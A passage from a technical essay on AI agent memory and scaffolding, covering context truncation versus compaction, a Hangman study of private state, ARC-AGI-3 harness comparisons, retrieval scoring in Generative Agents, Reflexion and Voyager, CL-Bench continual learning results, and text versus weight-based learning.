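GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost reasoning model from OpenAI, made no errors when it had the full history. Lencevicius then truncated the history to remove the fact. When the model could look the fact up again, it did so and still succeeded in all 200 tasks. Without a lookup, it succeeded in 15 of 200, close to chance. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, succeeded in all 200 tasks with the lookup and none without it, because it declined to choose an option when it no longer had the fact. The failures follow from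 the experiment's design, since a model cannot recall a fact that has been deleted and never reappears. The more useful result is that truncation did not reduce these models' success when they could look the fact up again.

Lencevicius also added one sentence to the prompt inviting GPT-6 Luna to carry forward any context it chose. This raised its success without a lookup from 7.5% to 28.5%. The model used the fact whenever its notes contained it, but they did in only 21.5% of the tasks, so its weakness was in deciding what to write down. In an exploratory comparison, the model with both summaries and notes succeeded in 92% of tasks where it had worked the fact out from clues, and in 43% where the fact had only appeared on the screen. The model may be more likely to keep its own conclusions.

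Truncation also cost 2.9 to 4.0 times as much as keeping the full history when the agent ran on GPT-6 Luna, even though it used fewer tokens. Providers charge less for text that repeats the beginning of an earlier request, and deleting the oldest turns changes the beginning.

### Hangman and the need for private state

Some information has to persist without appearing in the conversation. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) studied the game in which a host thinks of a secret word and a player guesses its letters.

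Suppose the board shows _ A _ E and the player guesses G. If the word is GAME, the host must fill in the G. If it is LAKE, the host must say there is no G. A model that sees only the public conversation receives exactly the same text in both cases. In symbols, it draws its reply *y* from

*P*(*y* | public history, latest guess)

and this distribution doesn't depend on the secret word. It can't give the right answer for both words. Writing the word into the conversation would solve the problem but ruin the game. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that no agent limited to the public history can keep a secret open and also stay consistent with it.

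The proof shows only that such an agent must fail for some secrets. A model that always chose GAME could be consistent without memory, because its weights would in effect store the word. It would be a poor host, though, and the argument holds for an agent that must make a new choice and stick to it.

Reasoning models can choose a word in their chain of thought, but chat interfaces have often discarded this text between turns. When Baldelli and colleagues tried Gemini 3 in November 2025, its reasoning summary showed it choosing GALAXY in the first turn. When asked whether the word contained an A, it said no, and its reasoning now referred to JUNGLE.

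In the main experiment, a simple program played the guesser for four turns and then split the conversation into several copies. In one copy, it asked the agent to reveal its word. In each of the others, it asked whether the secret was a particular candidate word. The five candidates all fitted the board and included the revealed word. The agent passed if it had not leaked the word earlier and confirmed only the word it had revealed. Baldelli and colleagues ran 50 games for each combination of model and method.

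The proposed remedy was a private working memory, a block of text hidden from the player that the scaffold inserts into every prompt. It has sections for goals, facts and current notes. In one version, the code makes the model update the block every turn. In another, the model decides when to call a memory tool. The table shows the percentage of Hangman games passed with the simplest editing method, where the model rewrites the whole block.

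| What the agent keeps | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Best of four existing memory systems | 6 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| All earlier reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Private memory, updated when the model chooses | 50 | 72 | 12 | 78 |
| Private memory, updated every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

The existing memory systems failed because they stored the conversation, which never contained the word. Mem0, for example, recorded that the player wanted to guess the letter "h". The difference between the last two rows comes from executive control, since the models were less reliable when they also had to decide when to write to memory.

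Private memory was usually under 100 tokens, while keeping all the reasoning took about ten times as much text. Both methods worked, so the experiment shows that the agent needs some private record, but not that this record must be a separate component.

Results were more mixed in a second task, in which the agent played a patient with a hidden illness so that a medical student could practise diagnosis. With memory updates every turn, the four models scored 70%, 96%, 18% and 56%, in the same order as in the table. Qwen3 32B, which scored 18%, tended to reveal the illness, so storing a secret in memory doesn't ensure that the model will keep it.

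### How ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that tests whether an agent can learn unfamiliar rules by playing. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, describes a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells that the agent changes by pressing keys or selecting a cell. The agent receives no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the agent learned in earlier ones. An agent that forgets what a key does has to use extra moves to relearn it.

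The score, called relative human action efficiency, depends on the number of moves. Let *h* be the human baseline for a level, based on the median player, and *a* the number of actions the agent takes. If the agent needs more actions than the baseline, its credit for the level is

(*h* / *a*)²

If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that takes 40 gets 25% of the credit. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also describes this penalty. Later levels count for more. In one of Lencevicius's runs, an agent that cleared five of six levels scored 71.43, which is what weights of 1 to 6 would give (15 ÷ 21). Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions, so between moves an agent can think or calculate for as long as its budget allows.

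*Schema* (2026) lists three sets of games: 25 public ones with 183 levels, 55 semi-private ones, and 55 private ones for a competition. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, uses the semi-private set for its verified scores. It considers the public games harder overall, but developers can study them and tune their agents to them. Scores on different sets are therefore not directly comparable.

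### Retained reasoning and compaction

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. It sends the model earlier boards, moves and visible replies, and invites the model to use its replies to keep notes for later turns. It discards the model's reasoning after each action and deletes the oldest messages when the history exceeds 175,000 characters.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of only 7.8% under these conditions. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. With retained reasoning, and with compaction instead of truncation, it scored 38.3% and used about one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI attributed the token savings to the model no longer having to work out the game again before every move. It estimated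 that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI ran this test on its own model, but ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet agreed that general settings available to every customer were legitimate, unlike a harness built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair. The comparison in that headline is between OpenAI's 38.3% on the public games and a verified 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, so the games differed as well as the settings.

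ARC Prize then began to report a second condition, the Provider Adapter, which uses each company's own features for managing context. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September 2026 for both harnesses on the semi-private games, with costs rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
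|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The headline figures, 62.7% for about $26,000 and 99.9% for about $19,000, come from different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, the two harnesses scored 62.7% and 98.6%, and at high effort they scored 54.8% and 99.9%. The Adapter was also about 3.66 times faster overall, and it used 49% fewer tokens on the combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved.

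A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against the older Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that these scores came from different harnesses, and that on the same harness Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. The better model therefore produced a large gain even with the harness unchanged, which matters for whether scaffolding can replace scaling.

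A model still has some memory under the Standard harness, as Astra's notes show. Astra developed a compact shorthand for the rules of each game and the moves it planned. In one game, it recorded which coordinates to click to rotate a mechanism or change its length. At maximum effort, it earned more than 60% of the available score with such notes, but it needed the Adapter for a near-perfect result.

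The best newer models have since scored so close to 100% that the benchmark barely distinguishes them. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Smaller models remained far behind, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%.

### Removing a mismatch or adding a faculty

The models were much more capable with better working memory, but part of the gain may come from restoring conditions they had learned to depend on. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning retained and long histories summarised, and its own products run them this way. A model trained like this is unlikely to copy its plans into visible notes, so it loses them when the Standard harness deletes its earlier reasoning. A model trained without retained reasoning might gain less from having it.

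The cleanest test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with retained reasoning and one without, and run both in each harness. The Hangman study offers weaker evidence that the benefit doesn't come only from training. The models had presumably never practised using its private memory format, which Baldelli and colleagues had devised, yet consistency still rose from near zero to as much as 100%.

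A second problem is that OpenAI changed two settings together and reported only their combined effect. In ARC Prize's table, the Adapter raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none, when Astra should have had little or no reasoning to retain. This suggests that compaction, or some other feature of the Adapter, can raise scores substantially even without retained reasoning.

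Lencevicius separated the effects of the components using another company's model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. He tested it on four public games in four configurations, with one counted run per game in each configuration. The scores are means over the four games.

| When the history gets too long | Invitation to take notes | Earlier reasoning retained | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the oldest turns | Yes | No | 9.2 |
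| Summarise | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarise | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarise | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Switching from truncation to summaries closed 86% of the gap between the Standard harness and the Adapter, even though the model still discarded its reasoning. Removing the invitation to take notes then lowered the score by 27 points, and retaining the reasoning more than made up for this. These figures suggest that notes and retained reasoning are partial substitutes, since both carry the model's conclusions forward and the agent does badly when it has neither. Nobody tested both together, so it's unclear how much they would add to each other.

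Lencevicius stresses that the numbers are fragile. He chose the four games partly because the published gap between the harnesses was large. Two runs of the same game in the same Standard configuration scored 58 and 18. He also replaced a run that had ended in an error. Counting the original run would raise the third row to 49.7 and reduce the share of the gap that he attributes to retained reasoning from 57% to 35%. The gain from summaries is better supported, because the score rose in all four games, though in one only from 6 to 11.

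How the agent sees the board also matters. *VISTA* (2026) modified the official ARC-AGI-3 setup one component at a time and reached a score of 47.32 after giving the model images of the board. It then added compaction, two note files and a store of past images that the model could inspect again. Images take up less of the context window than long grids of numbers, so using them also leaves the model more room in working memory.

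### Log files, scripts and simpler agents

An agent can also keep its working state outside the context window. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a result for Claude Opus 5 with Strands' own open-source scaffold. The scaffold writes every board and move to a log file. In each round it starts a new agent, which searches the log, writes and runs scripts, and saves its next moves to another file. The files hold the history, so the design doesn't depend on one long conversation. The agents produced 734 scripts over 25 games.

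Strands Agents compares its 99.95% with the model's official 30.16%. Its 25 games match the size of the public set, while the official score comes from the semi-private games. The model also had no tools for running code in the official test. The two scores therefore differ in games, memory and tools. Strands Agents mentions no outside verification in its post, and ARC Prize does not verify community results by default. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* makes the same point about other results on the public games, including one from NVIDIA's AVO harness, which scored 100% with Opus 5 according to Strands Agents.

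Public games also make it hard to tell general skill from preparation. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports an earlier test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a handcrafted harness, scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Strands scaffold uses general tools such as file search, so it may transfer better, but only a test on unseen games could show whether it does.

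One entry to ARC Prize's 2026 competition, which runs small open models on hidden games, suggests that more scaffolding is not always better. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the three winners of the first round, which closed on 30 June. The third-placed entry, forge, could generate several candidate moves, use an arbiter to choose between them, and restrict the agent to safe moves when it was unsure, but all of these features were turned off in its best run.

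The winning entry, the Duck, simply deleted its oldest messages, and its developers found that handcrafted tools made the model worse. The Duck still had memory, because it wrote and ran Python code that kept the game's state in variables. Lencevicius reports that it also passed a structured note about the game's rules, goals and open questions from turn to turn. Another competitor later added one layer at a time to an agent based on the Duck. Almost every layer left the score at or below its starting level, with differences no larger than the variation between runs.

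## Long-term memory: storing experience and using it later

Working memory supports the current task, while long-term memory consists of the information the scaffold saves for later tasks and its method for retrieving the relevant parts.

People use episodic memory to store experiences and use them later. In the account Herd relies on, an experience activates a pattern across many areas of the cortex. When a later situation matches part of that pattern, the hippocampus and the tissue around it fill in the rest and return it to working memory. For example, the smell of sunscreen can bring back a particular beach, the people who were there and an argument about parking.

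Most agents imitate this with a search over text:

1. The code writes a record of an event, usually a sentence or two with the time.
2. A neural network turns the record into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Later, the code turns a description of the present situation, called the query, into an embedding too.
4. It scores each stored record against the query.
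5. It copies the best-scoring records into the prompt.

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings **a** and **b**, treated as arrows from the same point:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A query about hairbrushes can therefore find a record about combs even if they share no words. As with the sunscreen, a partial match brings back the whole record, including details that the query lacked. But the agent can retrieve only what somebody wrote down. Herd called storing only text files a substantial limitation compared with human memory, which also holds sights and sounds, though he thought text alone might work well in practice.

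### Scoring three memories

Similarity alone would ignore whether a memory is fresh or matters much. *Generative Agents* (2023), which used GPT-3.5 to run 25 characters in a simulated village, introduced a rule that adds three quantities:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the agent last retrieved the memory. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the memory is stored. In the village, cleaning a room got a 2, and asking someone out on a date got an 8. Relevance is the memory's cosine similarity to the query. The code rescales each quantity so that the lowest value among the stored memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Each term can have its own weight, but the project set all three to 1. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use this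 scheme.

Suppose the hairbrush agent has three memories, and its query is "The search for a hairbrush found nothing". The table shows made-up raw values, with the rescaled values after the arrows.

| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This shop lists combs under "styling tools" | 400 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 6 → 0.71 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 1.71 |
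| Payment failed because the card had expired | 100 | 0.61 → 0.55 | 8 → 1.00 | 0.55 → 0.00 | 1.55 |
| Opened the shop's home page | 1 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.60 → 0.20 | 1.20 |

The useful memory scores higher, but only slightly. Rescaling can also exaggerate small differences. The village simulation lasted two game days. A memory not retrieved for those 48 hours would still have a raw recency of 0.79, but rescaling would turn this into 0 if it were the lowest value in the store. The model also rates importance only once, so an agent that rated a discount code as trivial when it appeared would keep that rating after the code became valuable.

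### Choosing the cue

Now suppose the agent's query is the vaguer "Trouble ordering from this shop". If the three similarities become 0.60, 0.70 and 0.65, the scores become 0.71, 2.55 and 1.50. The memory about styling tools falls from first to last, and the agent reads the one about an expired card instead, although the stored memories have not changed.

Herd claimed that memory and executive control strengthen each other. Control can direct a query at the part of the task that is failing, which retrieves a more useful memory. Once control has detected a failure, memory can also supply an alternative to simply retrying. Herd also expected retrieval to help working memory, since a context window with a few relevant records is less cluttered than one with the whole past.

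The claim is stronger than saying that both parts are useful. Let *S*(control, memory) be an agent's success rate, with 1 for a part that is present and 0 for one that is absent. If the parts reinforce each other, memory should add more when control is present:

*S*(1, 1) − *S*(1, 0) > *S*(0, 1) − *S*(0, 0)

A direct test needs all four versions of the agent. Three well-known projects from 2023 each tested some of these versions through ablation, which means removing parts of an agent to see what each part contributes.

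### Three agents from 2023

*Generative Agents* combined its memory store with reflection. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the code showed the model the last 100 records and asked it for three broad questions those records could answer. The code searched the store for records relevant to each question, then asked the model for general conclusions and the records that supported them. These conclusions went back into the store, where later reflections could build on them.

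Reflections changed one character's answer when he was asked which acquaintance he would spend an hour with. With only raw observations, Klaus chose his neighbour Wolfgang because he had met him most often, though the two only ever passed each other in the dormitory. When the store also held reflections, including one that he was devoted to his research, Klaus chose Maria, who shared that interest.

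To test the parts, 100 people each ranked answers from different versions of a character by how believable they were. A statistical method then converted the rankings into ratings.

| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 |
| Observations and plans | 26.88 |
| Observations only | 25.64 |
| A crowdworker playing the character | 22.95 |
| None of the three | 21.21 |

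Observations account for about half of the total gain, and plans and reflections for the rest. The test did not include a version with control but no memory, which would hardly be possible for reflection because reflection needs stored events to work on. The test also measured whether the characters were convincing, not whether they succeeded at anything.

A party in the village came closer to a test of success. One character invited twelve others to a Valentine's Day party, and five came. Three of the seven who stayed away said they had other commitments. The other four said in interviews that they were interested, but they did not plan to go on the day. The invitation was in their memory, but no control process had turned it into a plan. Another character, Tom, retrieved a record of what he should discuss at the party but missed the one that said there would be a party, so he doubted that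 it was happening.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) studied agents that attempt the same task repeatedly. After each failure, a model reads the full record of the attempt and writes a note on what went wrong and what to try instead. The last few notes are included in the prompt for the next attempt, so the design needs no similarity search.

One test used 134 household tasks in a text-based game, such as finding a tomato and chilling it in the fridge. A rule stopped an attempt when the agent repeated an action more than three times with the same result or took more than 30 actions. The agent that saved reflections completed 130 tasks within 12 rounds of attempts. The comparison agent had the same stopping rule and could start again, but it saved no reflections. It stopped improving between the sixth and seventh rounds. In the notation above, the experiment compares *S*(1,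 1) with *S*(1, 0). It supports Herd's view that detecting failure is more useful when the agent remembers past failures, but it includes no agent without the stopping rule.

A second test used questions that require reasoning over several passages. Shinn and colleagues compared an agent that saw its last attempt in full with one that also wrote a reflection on it. The reflection raised accuracy by 8 percentage points. However, the agent learned after each attempt whether its answer matched the answer key, and deployed agents seldom get this feedback. Each agent also retried tasks it had already failed, so the results don't show that a lesson from one task helps with a different one.

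*Voyager* (2023), an agent that plays the building game Minecraft, was designed to carry lessons from one task to the next. *VoyagerVision* (2025), which extends it, describes three cooperating parts. One proposes the next task based on what the agent has and sees, another writes a program to do it, and a critic checks the result and sends back advice after a failure. The agent stores successful programs in a skill library and can later reuse or combine them. For example, a skill for making a wooden pickaxe can become part of a plan to mine stone.

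In *Voyager*, control and memory depend on each other by design, since the critic determines what the library contains. The paper tested six design choices by changing each in turn, including versions without the library and without the critic. This measures how much each part contributes when the others are in place. But no version lacked both the library and the critic, so these ablations can't show whether the library would contribute less without the critic. The 2023 experiments therefore make Herd's claim plausible, but none of them tests the inequality.

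### Deciding what is worth remembering

Later studies give better evidence for the narrower claim that judging an experience before storing it can make the memory more useful. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trained agents to adapt over several attempts at a game and varied what the agents carried from one attempt to the next. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, agents scored 34.8 with raw records of earlier attempts, 56.4 with reflections alone, and 55.9 with both. Reflections alone also did best in Minesweeper and in a simulated web shop, perhaps because they are shorter and more focused.

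In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), removing the memory of past reflections slowed a small model's learning in a grid game, while removing reflection itself also lowered its final score. But the paper warns that memory can carry early mistakes into later attempts and make recovery harder when a model reflects poorly or when the environment is complex and partly random.

Early designers wrote the rules for storing and discarding memories by hand. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes a move towards training models to make these decisions by reinforcement learning. This is difficult because the value of a record may not become clear until much later, when the agent needs it or is misled by it.

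*Memory-R1* (2025) trains a memory manager to choose whether to add, update, or delete a record, or leave the memory store unchanged. Suppose the store says that a customer likes cheese pizza. The manager should add a record if she mentions her brother's birthday, and update the old one if she says she likes cheese pizza most with mushrooms. It should delete the old record if she contradicts it, and change nothing if she merely repeats it. A separate model, the answer agent, uses the store to answer a question, and the manager earns a reward if the answer is correct. As *MMLA* (2026) explains, the answer agent stays frozen while the manager learns. A change in the number of correct answers therefore reflects the manager's choices rather than improvement in the answer agent.

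Training changes how models handle memory. *Agentic Memory* (2026) reports cases in which an untrained agent stored everything a student said or failed to notice that an old preference no longer held. In *AtomMem* (2026), a model came to read from memory much less often during training, and to create, update and delete records much more often. Updates remained rare compared with new records, but performance dropped sharply on every benchmark when the update operation was removed. Removing deletion made little difference in tasks where facts seldom conflicted, but mattered more when storage space was limited.

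These systems turn memory management into a learned form of executive control, which fits Herd's account. It is less clear how well the learned behavior transfers. *DeltaMem* (2026), which presents a rival method, points out that Memory-R1's two models were trained directly on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations that researchers also use to compare memory systems. Good results on LoCoMo may partly reflect that training.

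### Continual Learning Bench

A system can recall every past event and still fail to improve. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) introduce CL-Bench, a test of continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience during deployment. They contrast it with benchmarks such as LoCoMo and MemoryBench, which they classify as tests of recall over long conversations. An agent can succeed at a recall test by finding the right passage. CL-Bench gives the agent a series of problems that share a hidden structure, and often no single past record contains that structure. To forecast furniture sales, for example, the agent has to infer growth rates from yearly reports that each cover only one of three shops.

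Experts in each of the six domains checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience with early problems should help with later ones. The structure had to be specific to the task, so that a model couldn't already know it from training. The database task disguises the column names and stores some prices in cents and others in dollars. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so part of what the agent has learned becomes false.

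A strong model can score well without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues run each system in two ways. In stateful mode, it keeps its experience from one problem to the next. In stateless mode, it starts each problem afresh. The gain is the difference, which they divide by the room for improvement:

normalized gain = (stateful reward − stateless reward) / (maximum reward − stateless reward)

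In the sales task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.835 out of 1 with its full history and 0.432 without it. That is an improvement of 0.403 out of a possible 0.568, or a normalized gain of 71%. The table gives this system's normalized gain in all six tasks, calculated the same way from the published totals.

| Task | What experience can reveal | Problems | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting furniture sales | Growth rates and effects of price | 12 | 71% |
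| Answering questions from a database | Disguised names, units and formats | 40 | 25% |
| Monitoring radio channels | Which channels exist, including silent ones | 90 | 24% |
| Fixing bugs | The layout and tests of two code projects | 19 | 23% |
| Estimating survival in a fictional disease | Risk factors shared by differently coded studies | 20 | 7% |
| Playing poker | The fixed strategies of three types of opponent | 120 | 3% |

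The average of 25.4% was the highest of any system tested. Sales forecasting accounted for nearly half of it, and the system learned very little in the last two tasks.

### Full history against dedicated memory

The system with this top score kept the whole history in the context window and had no special memory. The alternatives included a notepad that the model rewrites as it works; the memory system Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step; and ACE, which revises a playbook of lessons after every problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps one long conversation and compacts it when necessary. In the next table, reward measures overall performance, where 0 is GPT-5.4 without memory and 100% is the maximum. The cost is for one run through all six tasks.

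| Model | Memory | Reward | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |

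Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history outperforms dedicated memory on most tasks. This is clearest for the notepad and for ACE, which also cost over three times as much as the full history with the same model. The result is closer for Mem0, whose average gain with GPT-5.4 was practically equal to that of full history. Full history earned more reward in four of the six tasks, while Mem0 did better at fixing bugs and querying the database.

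The gains are also less precise than they look, because Asawa and colleagues averaged five stateful runs for nearly every system but ran each stateless version only once. In poker, the stateless totals for GPT-5.4 ranged from 64.5 to 141.9 big blinds (the game's betting unit), depending on which memory system the researchers had switched off. Some of that spread may come from differences in the scaffolds, but some is probably due to chance, which directly affects the measured gain.

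The comparison also favours full history because the longest series has only 120 problems, whereas designers build long-term memory mainly for histories too long to fit in a context window. A customer's purchases over five years, for example, may not fit, so the agent has to select from them. Still, CL-Bench shows that selection loses useful information even in fairly short series, at least with these models from early 2026.

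This seems to conflict with the Sokoban result, where reflections beat raw records. One difference is that the Sokoban agents had practised with the kind of memory they used, while the systems in CL-Bench combined general models with memory formats that other people had designed. Another is that a failed puzzle shows fairly clearly what the next attempt needs, whereas in the sales task, a figure that looks unimportant in the first year may become evidence of a trend in the fourth, and a short note is likely to omit it.

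### When experience misleads

Memory sometimes made agents perform worse. Across 120 hands of poker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds without memory and only 115 with a notepad. The opponents changed during the series, so notes about one opponent may have hurt the agent's play against the next.

An agent forecasting sales scored 0.945 on one forecast and decided that it had predicted too many sales of a bed frame in New York. It replaced the growth in its forecast with an almost flat line of about 228 a year. That forecast scored 0.936, and the agent now decided that it had predicted too few. Its next forecast rose from 321 to 580 over five years, or about 16% a year. The agent had seen several years of data by then, but it gave more weight to the latest result than to all of that data.

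In the disease task, an agent ignored evidence it had already gathered. Each study measured only some of the relevant variables, so the agent needed earlier studies to fill the gaps. By the fifteenth study, it had come across family history, a protein ratio and scores on cognitive tests, but it concluded that patient groups defined by these variables belonged to some other study and did not apply. It then submitted the same three survival figures for 28 of the 36 groups, which earned almost no reward.

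More storage would not have helped in that case, because the agent never searched its earlier evidence for the missing variables. This supports one part of Herd's claim, that memory depends on control. The poker result is evidence against the more optimistic view that adding memory to a capable model at least does no harm. An agent also needs to judge when a lesson no longer applies. Asawa and colleagues commonly saw systems keep early, incorrect beliefs after feedback had contradicted them.

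Asawa and colleagues separated these problems by dividing the gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first problem after the conditions change, when the agent has only older experience to draw on. Plasticity is the gain on the problems that follow, when it has fresh feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad had the most stability but adapted less well to new information. ACE and GPT-5.4 with full history had almost no stability. Most of their improvement came from repeated exposure to the same conditions, and their performance dropped whenever the conditions changed.

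### Text records or new weights

All the systems tested in CL-Bench keep the model's weights fixed and learn only through text. A developer can instead train the model further on its experience, so that what it learns is stored in the weights and takes up no space in the prompt.

| | Text records | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The next call can use a new record | The developer has to prepare examples and run training |
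| Capacity | The store can grow indefinitely, but only what the search finds and the window can hold affects a call | Lessons take up no context, but all of them share the same weights |
| Legibility | People can read, correct or delete a record | Nobody can read a lesson off the weights, and it is hard to remove one cleanly |
| Forgetting | Records last until something rewrites them, but a search can miss them | New training can damage older knowledge |

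Storing facts through weight updates risks forgetting, because each update alters weights that earlier updates have already changed. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tests a simple case in which a model learns 20 facts one at a time, each through its own weight update, and checks whether all the earlier facts remain usable. The comparison is the original model with the relevant fact in its prompt, where adding a twentieth fact doesn't affect the other nineteen.

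*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on a small model, Qwen3-8B. Two of them, GEPA and ACE, changed only text. GEPA does this by repeatedly rewriting the model's instructions. Four others changed all the weights, and two of those four used forms of self-distillation, in which the model learns partly from its own earlier outputs. The last two compressed context into small additions or temporary changes to the network.

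In the first experiment, the model learned to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, then biology. GEPA raised its accuracy in finance by almost 40%, but nearly all of this gain disappeared after the biology stage. SDFT, a self-distillation method that pulls the model towards its previous answers while it learns new ones, was the only method to finish at or above its starting level in all three areas.

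The ranking changed when the task was to replace outdated facts, using monthly copies of Wikipedia. GEPA learned the new facts best, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 (on a scale from 0 to 1). SDFT did worse, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. The pull towards old answers had protected skills in the first experiment, but here it kept the model close to outdated beliefs and damaged others. GRPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning method, best balanced learning new facts with retaining unchanged ones.

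In a third experiment, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 in order and predicted whether each share price would rise in the next 30 days. GRPO did badly with such a noisy reward. SDFT's accuracy on years it hadn't yet trained on rose from about 50% to 62%. ACE fitted past years better but failed on future ones. The 62% figure deserves some caution because fewer future years remain for testing as training advances, so it rests on the least data. A rising market could also have inflated it if the model usually predicted a rise.

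*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that text methods alone are insufficient in most of these situations. That conclusion is too broad to cover all text memory, because the paper tested only some kinds. GEPA and ACE each carried one evolving document from stage to stage. Generative Agents kept separate records and searched them, but none of the eight methods tested did this. Such a system could store its finance instructions and retrieve them when a finance question arrived, so much of the forgetting may come from rewriting a shared document rather than from using text.

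The best argument for storing lessons as text is that an agent can learn from a single experience, and people can inspect and undo what it learned. Shinn and colleagues add that a written reflection can identify which action to change, while a numerical reward only measures how well the whole attempt went. If the hairbrush agent learns that one shop keeps brushes under "styling tools", a note is quick to write and exact, and someone can delete it when the shop reorganises its website. Retraining a model for that one fact would be slow and might disturb other things it has learned. The 71% gain in sales forecasting also shows that a capable model can learn a good deal with its weights fixed.

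The case for changing the weights is strongest when an agent needs a skill it can't carry out from instructions. The fourth experiment in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* gave agents chains of linked tasks in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. Without training, Qwen3-8B completed no chain longer than one step. After training on a stronger model's successful runs, it completed 40% of three-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. An ACE playbook also helped, raising a larger model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. These results aren't directly comparable, because the models differed and only Qwen3-8B learned from a stronger one. Nobody has yet published a CL-Bench result for a frontier model that updates its own weights, so it is still unclear how the two approaches compare at that scale.

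A developer can also combine the two. *Memory-R1* and *AtomMem* change the weights so that the model manages its text memory better. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) tested a similar combination, in which an agent has a library of skills and also trains on reflections about its failures. Removing this training while keeping the library lowered the agent's scores in two noisy test environments from 45.9 to 43.7 and from 12.3 to 9.5. The hairbrush agent might similarly keep one shop's category name in a note and learn from training the general habit of looking under other names when a search finds nothing.

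## Can scaffolding stand in for a larger or better-trained model?

Herd's claim that agents could gain abilities without much larger models treats the scaffold as a partial substitute for scaling, which means training models with more computation. The argument has four premises:

1. Language models lack certain capacities, such as lasting memory and control over their own reasoning.
2. Code and extra calls to the model can supply these capacities.
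3. This costs less than training a better model.
4. The gain persists as models improve.

The evidence on memory strongly suggests that models lack something code can supply, since changing only the harness raised ARC-AGI-3 scores by tens of points. The premises about cost and persistence are more doubtful, because a scaffold may need many extra calls for every task and the next model may do the same work without it.

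### Compute-equivalent gain

Comparing a scaffold with a larger model requires a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, would have to grow to give the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

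1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with compute *C*.
2. Measure the higher score *p\** that the same model reaches with the scaffold or other enhancement.
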